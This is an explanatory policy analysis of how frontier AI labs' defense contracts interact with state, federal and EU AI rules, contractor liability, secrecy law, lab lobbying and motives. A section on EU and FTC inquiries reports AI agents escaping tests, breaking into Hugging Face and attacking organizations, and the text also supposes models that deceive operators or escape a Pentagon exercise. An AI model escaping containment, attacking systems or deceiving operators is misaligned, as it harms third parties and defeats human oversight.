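New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also describes the two laws as similar in many respects. Like California, New York defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained, not by its customers.

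Under the revised act, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. If the office accepted a federal scheme that covered military models, incident reports about them might go to the federal government and stay classified, which would be close to a defense exemption even though the statute doesn't contain one.

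Colorado's 2024 AI Act exempted people performing work "under, or in connection with" contracts with the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA, unless the work involved AI systems used for decisions about employment or housing. Of the American laws discussed here, this one came closest to exempting a company because of who its customer was. A contractor could have argued that much of its ordinary development took place "in connection with" its defense contract.

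That exemption never took effect. Colorado repealed the act on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the replacement dropped the old act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Its definition of a developer has no exception for defense contractors, but most military uses do not involve such decisions. The law also does not require anyone to give consumers information that federal law prohibits them from disclosing.

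A lab's usage policy can keep its chatbot outside the Colorado law. The law's definition of covered technology excludes a tool that answers questions or generates content if nobody markets or intends it for the decisions the law covers and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. OpenAI's usage policy may therefore do more than a Pentagon contract to exempt ChatGPT from the law.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's legal challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reports that a court has stayed enforcement of both the old and new laws until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. California's is therefore the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026.

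### What federal agencies must do instead

Federal rules for the government's own AI depend largely on whether a model is part of a "national security system". The legal definition covers systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and systems that handle classified information. It excludes routine business software, such as payroll and personnel management, unless that software handles classified information.

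In April 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on high-impact AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. The guidance does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. It therefore does not apply to a model that helps plan air strikes, though it probably applies to one that screens applicants for a civilian job at the Pentagon.

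President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 and an accompanying framework were supposed to fill this gap. The memorandum directed the Commerce Department to arrange safety testing of frontier models while "preserving the United States AI leadership", as Covington (2024) put it. The framework banned some uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights and removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. It required risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight for other high-impact uses, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive some requirements.

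The framework's standing became doubtful in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review everything the government had done under it. The revocation did not cancel the memorandum, but Congress never enacted the framework, so any president can drop or rewrite it without a vote.

The Brennan Center called the Biden-era rules "inadequate to begin with" and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further. The rules' main defect is that they bind agencies, which judge their own compliance. Someone the military wrongly tracked could not sue a lab for breaching them.

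The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also an internal rule. Such rules apply to suppliers mainly through procurement and program terms, as Modulos points out, so a lab has to follow them only as far as its contract requires.

Bills proposed in Congress would put more of this into law, but they impose no duties yet. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published a bill that would let the defense secretary designate high-consequence AI uses, including those in nuclear command. Another bill, S. 4656, lists model behavior of concern to the Pentagon, such as deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action.

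### Who pays when a military product fails

Defense suppliers have one protection that an ordinary AI company lacks. In 1983 David Boyle, the copilot of a Marine Corps helicopter, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outward and that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by 5–4 that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect under state law if it proves three things:

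1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met those specifications.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that if the military chose a design, juries should not second-guess that choice by making the contractor pay. But the Court said the defense would fail if, for example, an officer ordered stock helicopters by model number, because the government would have made no decision about the hatch.

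An off-the-shelf chatbot resembles the stock helicopter because the Pentagon may choose Gemini over Grok, but it does not specify how Gemini should answer each question. A lab would have a better case if the Pentagon had set detailed requirements for a military version, tested it against them and approved the result. A request for "minimal refusal rates", the wording in the disputed OpenAI document, is arguably too vague. Even a detailed specification would cover only some of a model's behavior, whereas an engineer's drawing can specify a helicopter hatch completely.

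The duty to warn fits the labs' situation better. Their 2025 contracts provide for briefings on the risks of future models, and a lab could later use records of those briefings to show that it had warned the Pentagon. This gives labs a legal reason to be candid about dangers, but also to list every failure imaginable.

When the defense succeeds, an injured soldier may have nobody left to sue, because *Feres v. United States* (1950) generally bars members of the armed forces from suing the federal government for injuries connected with their service.

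The government contractor defense does not cover a lab's consumer products. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to specifications that the Pentagon had approved for another product.

### Secrets in court and in public records

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court accepted its claim of secrecy without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it mostly described mistakes and poor maintenance.

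The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, but it can also protect a private company from a lawsuit. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The government intervened to claim the privilege, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by 6–5. If a survivor of an air strike sued a lab whose model had helped select the target, the Pentagon could also intervene and claim the privilege. A dismissal would protect the lab even if it had wanted to defend its conduct openly.

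Secrecy also limits what the public can learn outside lawsuits over harm. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, but it exempts classified information, material protected by other statutes, and trade secrets and confidential business information. An agency can therefore black out a contract's targeting requirement as classified and its price as confidential business information.

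Defense work still exposes labs to some scrutiny they would otherwise avoid. The Intercept could sue under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, but not for Anthropic's contract with a bank, because the act does not cover private companies' files.

### One lab, three models

Suppose a large American lab sells a general-purpose model to the public, including in Europe. It also fine-tunes a version for the Pentagon's classified network and trains another model from scratch that only US defense and intelligence agencies use. All three models exceed California's computing threshold.

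| Rule | Public model | Military version | Government-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply | Do not apply to this version, which is not on the EU market | Do not apply, since it is not on the EU market |
| California: published safety framework | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| California: transparency report | Applies | Applies if the lab substantially modified the model; redactions allowed | Applies; redactions allowed |
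| California: incident reports | Apply | Apply unless the contract strictly conflicts | Apply unless the contract strictly conflicts |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Applies if the lab sells it for decisions about consumers | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant |
| White House civilian guidance | Covers agencies' ordinary high-impact uses | Does not cover the classified network | Does not cover national security systems |
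| Lawsuits over injuries | No contractor defense for public sales | Defense possible if the Pentagon specified the relevant feature | Defense possible on the same condition |
| Freedom of information | No access to the lab's private contracts | Access to the Pentagon's contract, with secrets removed | Access to the agency's contract, with secrets removed |

New York's rules from January 2027 will mostly resemble California's, apart from the possible federal alternative for incident reports.

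Separating the products does little to reduce the lab's duties for the public model. If the lab discovers during military work that all three models can deceive their operators, it still has to address that risk in the public one. A secrecy clause might prevent the lab from revealing how it found out, but it would still have to assess the public model.

Incident reporting is much weaker for the two government products, even where the law applies. The litigation over Claude showed that a lab may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, in which case it can report only the incidents it is told about. California also has no way to inspect the Pentagon's computers. For these products, the lab's lack of access may prevent more reporting than any exemption in the statute.

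The table also applies only if the lab keeps the products separate. If the lab started selling the government-only model to European banks, the EU's model duties would apply, even if intelligence agencies had used the model first.

### The Commission's planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic both had Pentagon contracts when the EU began to question them about AI agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in a report carried by Euronext said the companies had told the European Commission before going public.

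The AI Office usually prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those talks don't resolve its concerns (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In this case, it found the documents the labs had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, including whether the labs run models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

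The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter and cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the labs' replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not announced a finding against either lab.

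The legal dispute in these accounts concerns the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company releases a model, rather than defense. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe.

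Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the exemption, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase, though, describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory better than an accident. The exemption also ends when the company releases the model, so the lab would have a harder time arguing that the Act did not apply if one of the escaped models was already on sale in Europe. Alternatively, the people Bloomberg cited suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

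American regulators have also scrutinized defense suppliers. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both labs on October 14.

These cases are good evidence that a Pentagon contract does not protect the whole company from civilian regulators. They are weaker evidence about the exemptions, because the incidents involved the labs' own tests and not a military customer's operations. If a government-only model escaped from a Pentagon exercise and broke into a French hospital's network, the lab could argue that the model was never placed on the EU market and had an exclusively military purpose. The AI Office might then have no case under the AI Act, although French prosecutors could still investigate the break-in under criminal law.

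## What the labs asked governments for in the name of national security

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all responded. They did so a few months before the Pentagon's 2025 awards, so their submissions are a good record of what they wanted from the government as they became defense suppliers.

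Three kinds of request are easy to confuse. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, which would help a lab's public chatbot as much as its military products. A security partnership gives a lab benefits such as classified briefings and government testing, but need not change its legal duties. A defense exemption frees defense work from a civilian rule, as the EU AI Act does for exclusively military systems.

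### OpenAI's proposed exchange

OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws as part of a security partnership. In its March 13 submission, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary framework in which the government would receive "learnings and access" from AI companies "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from state legislation. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures that year.

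The Commerce Department would run the framework, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the office that tested frontier models. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and useful capabilities, and the government could set up testing on secure federal premises. OpenAI wanted the companies to receive:

- classified intelligence about threats, such as Chinese economic espionage
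- easier routes to government contracts, including national-security projects
- strong protection for any information they shared
- fewer barriers to their "internal work related to national security domains"
- "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security"

OpenAI's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in 2024, so OpenAI was presumably worried about similar bills that might follow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the same trade in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), which suggests the company meant the proposal seriously.

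This is the clearest evidence in any lab's own documents that the lab wanted relief from civilian rules in return for security cooperation. But the relief from state law depended on choosing to cooperate with a civilian department, so military work was neither necessary nor sufficient to get it.

OpenAI also seems to have offered little in return for relief from state law. It did not propose a minimum that a company had to share to earn this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test their models, without getting any such relief. OpenAI could reply that those agreements last only as long as the companies want them to, and that an incentive would bring in others, though participation under its proposal would still have been "purely voluntary".

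OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. The White House could on its own offer the partnership, but not preemption, which was the main thing OpenAI wanted in return.

### China, state laws and copyright

OpenAI justified many of its requests by citing competition with China. It argued that state AI laws helped Chinese developers because states could enforce them more easily against American companies, and that the resulting burden could "undermine our national security".

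State AI laws do burden American labs more than Chinese ones, because California can fine OpenAI but would struggle to collect from a Chinese lab whose model anyone can download. Congress would have the same trouble enforcing a federal law in China, so this is an argument against burdensome rules in general, not for moving them from the states to the federal government. The better argument for preemption is that complying with fifty versions of a rule costs more than complying with one, which doesn't depend on competition with China.

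OpenAI went further on copyright, asking the government to protect AI training under fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It called this "a matter of national security". OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to pay for data. It also said that OpenAI and Meta were using the recent success of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of it. DeepSeek's success therefore can't be their original reason for seeking those policies, although it may be a sincere additional one. The columnist disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic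 and a podcast at The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, but the point about timing doesn't depend on either connection.

Copyright is also a long way from defense work. The rule OpenAI wanted would cover a model that writes nothing but advertisements.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic wanted

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, in favor of a national framework "focused on protecting national security". It offered nothing in exchange. Google separately wanted the Commerce Department to lead voluntary tests for major risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

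Like OpenAI, Google saw government testing as a way to reduce other regulation, in this case abroad. It proposed that a lab's home government test models with capabilities critical to national security and that other countries accept the results, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere". If France accepted an American test of Gemini, Google could enter the French market without a second government evaluation, but France would have to trust a test run by the government of the country that gains most from Gemini's success.

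Google also cited security in asking the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that could show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. That concern is legitimate for a detailed list of a model's weaknesses, but much less so for a summary of how a company manages risk. Google argued that developers should not be liable when customers misuse their models, and it did not limit this argument to security work.

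Meta mainly defended open-weight models. It told the White House that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Nick Clegg had made a similar argument when Meta opened Llama to defense agencies. Platformer reported that Meta also wanted President Trump to issue an executive order declaring AI training fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta warned about the cost of fragmented state rules and urged federal agencies to use open models, partly because they suited national-security work.

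In its March 6 submission, Anthropic (2025) argued that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national-security risks, the law should require developers to test for them. So that the government could first gather that evidence, Anthropic wanted it to keep the AI Safety Institute and get classified computing for its tests. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, but it did not ask for preemption.

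Anthropic also made requests that would benefit itself. It asked for classified channels between the labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff and much more government buying of AI. Platformer compared its approach to hiding a pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic had presented its usual worries about AI risk in the language of national security. All four labs were writing for an administration that had little patience for talk of safety, so their language is weaker evidence of what they believed than their specific requests are.

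| Lab | Preemption of state AI laws | Security partnership | Defense exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in exchange for voluntary cooperation | A single point of contact at the Commerce Department, classified intelligence, faster clearances | Fewer barriers to internal national-security work, not specified |
| Google | Yes, for laws affecting frontier models | Voluntary testing led by the Commerce Department | No; keep existing risk rules for national-security uses |
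| Anthropic | Not requested | Government testing, classified channels, faster clearances | No; build on the October 2024 framework |
| Meta | Warned that fragmented state rules were costly | More government use of open models | None reported by Platformer or PYMNTS |

### How close the labs came to asking for a defense exemption

OpenAI's line about barriers to "internal work related to national security domains" comes closest, but OpenAI did not say which barriers it meant. It might have wanted legal protection for employees who test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which is risky without government approval, or it might have wanted something much broader.

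The other barriers OpenAI named were mostly obstacles to selling to the government. OpenAI complained that security approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial standards, and proposed a temporary waiver so agencies could experiment with real data sooner. It also said a facility clearance for classified work could take a year or longer. Faster approval would help OpenAI win defense customers but would not exempt ChatGPT from any consumer law.

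OpenAI suggested one outright national-security exemption from a civilian law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. OpenAI proposed exclusions for AI infrastructure such as power plants, including "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership". Because OpenAI justified the waiver by competition rather than military use, a plant that powered a data center for consumer chatbots could apparently have qualified without a Pentagon contract.

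Google wanted to keep the restrictions on how agencies use AI for national security, along with the minimum risk practices for high-impact uses. Anthropic encouraged the White House to build on the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum and framework. The labs gave up little by taking these positions, since the rules bind agencies and not suppliers. Still, a lab that hoped to use defense work to escape oversight could easily have asked the new administration to scrap the rules.

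### The campaign against state AI laws

The preemption campaign moved to Congress in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June, calling it too blunt. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

The White House released its AI Action Plan later that month. Georgetown Law linked the plan's stance on state regulation to OpenAI's March proposal and noted that specifics were "few and far between". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan but called for transparency standards for AI development as a next step.

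By August the other three labs, OpenAI, Meta and Google, were trying again to block state AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that they were pressing the White House and Congress after five states, including California and Texas, passed significant AI laws. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored-content interview, Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that states had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and that complying with the resulting patchwork of laws would be very difficult.

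Bill counts like Kaplan's 1,100 and OpenAI's 781 exaggerate the problem, because most bills never become law. Significant laws in five states are a smaller burden than those counts suggest, though a real one if the laws conflict.

Republican leaders in Congress next tried to put preemption into the annual defense authorization bill, and gave up in early December 2025. The bill appealed to them mainly because Congress passes one every year. The proposed preemption did not depend on whether a company worked for the military.

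Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some states' federal broadband money and called for recommendations on a national law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as OpenAI had recognized in its footnote, and neither could the recommendations that followed. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* noted that they left existing federal and state law unchanged and argued that they promoted nearly unrestricted development and use of AI.

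The campaign has not yet displaced the main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One of the federal bills under discussion in 2026, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Such a law might well replace state rules, but with duties for developers rather than immunity in exchange for voluntary access.

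### Which labs supported state laws

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first major lab to endorse SB 53, which the legislature had not yet passed. The company said it would have preferred a federal standard.

To soften the California bill, OpenAI proposed in an August 2025 letter to Newsom that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This was a modest version of the exchange it had proposed in March. Cooperating with the federal government would still replace complying with state rules, but California would make the concession itself, and a lab could also qualify by signing the EU code, which had nothing to do with American security.

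Meta did not endorse the bill but called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Elon Musk supported the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, but his company xAI is now challenging Colorado's AI law in court.

Anthropic had little to lose by supporting SB 53, because it already published much of what the law requires, and it may even benefit from a law that makes competitors do the same. But its endorsement still doesn't fit well with the theory that labs took up defense work to escape civilian law, because Anthropic was the first frontier lab on classified networks and also the most willing to accept state regulation. OpenAI fits the theory better, since it sought defense contracts and relief from state law in the same document.

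### The testing framework the White House would not publish

In 2026 the federal government began reviewing frontier models in private. Its main concern was cybersecurity, after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding vulnerabilities. On May 19 the White House discussed a planned executive order with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump signed the order on June 2.

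Under the order, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA runs the classified benchmarks, so a defense agency helps decide how the government treats a commercial product. The order also rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

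Officials finished a more detailed framework by the August 1 deadline and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Accounts of the meeting's outcome differ. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, while *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreement.

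The government appears to have chosen most of this secrecy. Publishing a test of hacking skill could help attackers, which is a good reason to classify the benchmarks. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework itself was not classified, so the White House could have published the procedures and kept the tests secret. Forlini could not establish whether it withheld the procedures for security reasons or because it did not want outside comment.

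The labs had some influence over the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on different users, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the labs had not seen the details before the August meeting. Both reports can be right if the labs had commented on an early draft but had not seen the final text.

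The labs had asked for their own information to be kept confidential, but none of these accounts describes a lab asking the White House to keep the rules secret. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for strong protection of company information, and the June order requires intellectual property safeguards and nondisclosure for models under review. A lab that hands over an unreleased model has good reason to want these protections, and the government could provide them while publishing the rules.

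Secrecy also hurts the labs in some ways. Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that the government would share test results with developers only "as appropriate", and that a developer could do little to challenge the decision to classify its model as covered. OpenAI and Anthropic had already complained about inconsistent reviews, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

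The labs had reason to complain. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. National security concerns thus gave the government more control over a lab's commercial products, even though no law required testing before release. Nolan, citing Axios, also describes a restriction that would limit a lab's own employees' access to a model during its review.

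The arrangement may still favor large labs over smaller ones. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that only participating companies would know the details. Smaller labs told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer government-approved closed models. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so their developers avoid a review but also miss out on whatever reassurance it provides. The exclusion is consistent with Meta's long-standing opposition to restrictions on open models, but there is no public evidence that Meta asked for it.

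Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A legally voluntary review can still be hard to refuse if an agency expects it before signing a contract.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what it contains. On August 3, five Democratic senators called for a public, technically grounded framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency rather than "buried inside the national security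 apparatus".

The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. OpenAI had proposed in 2025 that Commerce oversee its partnership "in coordination with the AI Czar", the president's AI adviser, which would give the White House a much weaker role than having staff report to it.

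### The NSA and cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The agency also reportedly wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

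OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Both sides wanted some secrecy, but not the same amount. The labs chose to limit access to particular findings, which is close to ordinary practice in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a bank's software usually tells the bank first and publishes after the bank has fixed it. The NSA's reported request would have gone much further by letting the agency influence which research the labs did.

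The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. An unpublished flaw makes the first job harder but can help with the second. If the agency controlled the research, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was withholding a flaw to allow time for a fix or to exploit it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing the same month, supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few labs. A pause at two American companies would not stop a Chinese lab from finding the same weakness, and would give the people who maintain encryption less time to replace it.

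## Competing explanations of the shift

In March 2025, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government on security in return for relief from state laws, so escaping civilian rules is a plausible motive. Critics, journalists and the labs have suggested five others: revenue, the change in US politics, rivalry among the labs, a belief that democracies must lead in AI, and a wish to influence how armed forces use it. Several may be true at once, but they imply different things about when the labs would change their own rules, what terms they would accept and what they would give up.

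### Revenue

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) describes the prospect of Pentagon funding as "too tempting to refuse". Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that AI companies felt pressure to show returns after the industry spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Erica Brescia, an investor at Redpoint Ventures, told Hays that defense contracts were hard to win but brought in large sums and long-term growth.

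If money was the main reason, the contracts should have been large compared with the labs' other sales. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. A securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026 gives the company's revenue for comparison.

Dubach argues in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that the labs are trying to copy Palantir's business. Palantir had revenue of $4.48 billion in 2025, of which about $2.4 billion (53.7%) came from governments.

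| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in the quarter | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| The same, annualized | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| $100 million a year from the Pentagon, as a share | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| A government business as big as Palantir's, as a share | 43% | 3.5% |

The contract was small for Anthropic even at its ceiling, and the Pentagon initially committed only about 1% of that amount. But when Anthropic made its decisions in 2024 and 2025, a government business like Palantir's would have transformed the company, and it could not have known how fast its civilian sales would grow. Potential government revenue is a weaker explanation for Google and Meta, which already earned well over $100 billion a year from other customers.

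The $100 million figure also leaves out follow-on contracts, sales through contractors such as Palantir, and the benefit to investors such as Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the labs' models through their own clouds. Across all companies, the Pentagon's follow-on production awards under flexible agreements of this kind rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

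The largest factor these explanations omit is the harm the government can do to a lab's other business. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's and Trump's measures against it would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the most its contract could pay in a year. Staying on good terms with the Pentagon was therefore worth far more than the contract. But this explains the labs' caution in 2026 better than their decisions in 2024, when nobody had seen the government punish an American AI company this way.

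Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is hard to explain by revenue alone, because Hegseth had already threatened the designation. The refusal did bring in some customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Marketing also seems an unlikely motive, because Anthropic would have been taking an enormous risk for publicity it couldn't count on.

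### The change in US politics

Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* dates the shift to Donald Trump's election victory and reports that technology companies have since abandoned years of restrictions on military work. Brescia also cited the "changing political landscape". If the election caused the shift, the labs would have changed their rules after November 5, 2024.

| Date | Change | Relative to the election | Civilian AI rules in force | Rules the lab could foresee |
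|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI removes its military ban | 10 months before | Reporting duties under the 2023 executive order | EU AI Act, agreed the month before |
| June 6, 2024 | Anthropic allows exceptions for agencies | 5 months before | The same order | EU AI Act; Colorado's AI Act, signed in May; California's SB 1047 |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense agencies | 1 day before | The same order | EU duties, due in stages from 2025; Colorado's act |
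| February 4, 2025 | Google drops its pledge | 3 months after | The EU's first bans, two days old | EU duties for general-purpose models, due in August; Colorado's act |
| June–July 2025 | Four labs win Pentagon contracts | 7–8 months after | The EU's bans | EU model duties, weeks away; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |

Three of the four policy changes came before the election. OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the military by October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Microsoft and Palantir had included its GPT-4 model in a classified service they offered to defense and intelligence agencies that August. OpenAI had no way to know who would win when it changed its policy in January 2024, though Meta might have been preparing for a Trump victory.

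The election may still have affected how far the labs moved into defense work. OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, Google's policy change, the 2025 contracts and the "any lawful use" directive all came after it. In June 2025 the Army swore in technology executives, including one from Meta, as reserve officers. A company that would have accepted some defense work under either party could go further under an administration that welcomed it and punished refusal.

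Others trace the shift to older changes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists begins in 1993, when the Pentagon warned contractors that military spending would collapse, and follows two decades of attempts, under both parties, to win back Silicon Valley. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a unit there to speed up purchases. By 2024 the Pentagon was signing about 7,400 flexible agreements a year, up from 1,700 in 2019. These agreements suited technology firms but came with less oversight. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisitions chief, warned that they could facilitate "sweetheart deals".

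Toh and Mullins go back further, to the outsourcing that began in the late 1970s. Public Seminar (2026), reviewing Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, describes technology firms fusing with the state, a departure from Silicon Valley's earlier free-market ideals. These histories explain well why the Pentagon needed private suppliers and how buying from them became easier. They explain less well why companies that had banned military use dropped those bans in 2024.

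One commentator suggested to Salon (2026) that Anthropic, in refusing the Pentagon's terms, might be betting on rewards from a Democratic administration in 2029. That is possible, but if political calculation can explain both accepting and refusing the terms, neither choice could count as evidence against that explanation.

### Rivalry among the labs

An AI executive told Hays in November 2024 that companies were in a "massive land grab" for military business. On this view, a lab might take a small or unprofitable contract to stop a competitor from becoming the military's standard supplier. If competition explains the shift, labs would be expected to follow one another quickly into military work and accept weaker terms when a competitor is ready to replace them.

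The timing fits the rivalry explanation fairly well. All four labs loosened their limits on military use within 13 months, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won matching contracts within a month of one another. But the Pentagon's growing interest in language models and the models' improvement could have produced the same pattern, since both gave each lab more reason to sell whatever its rivals did. Rivalry also does not explain why OpenAI moved first.

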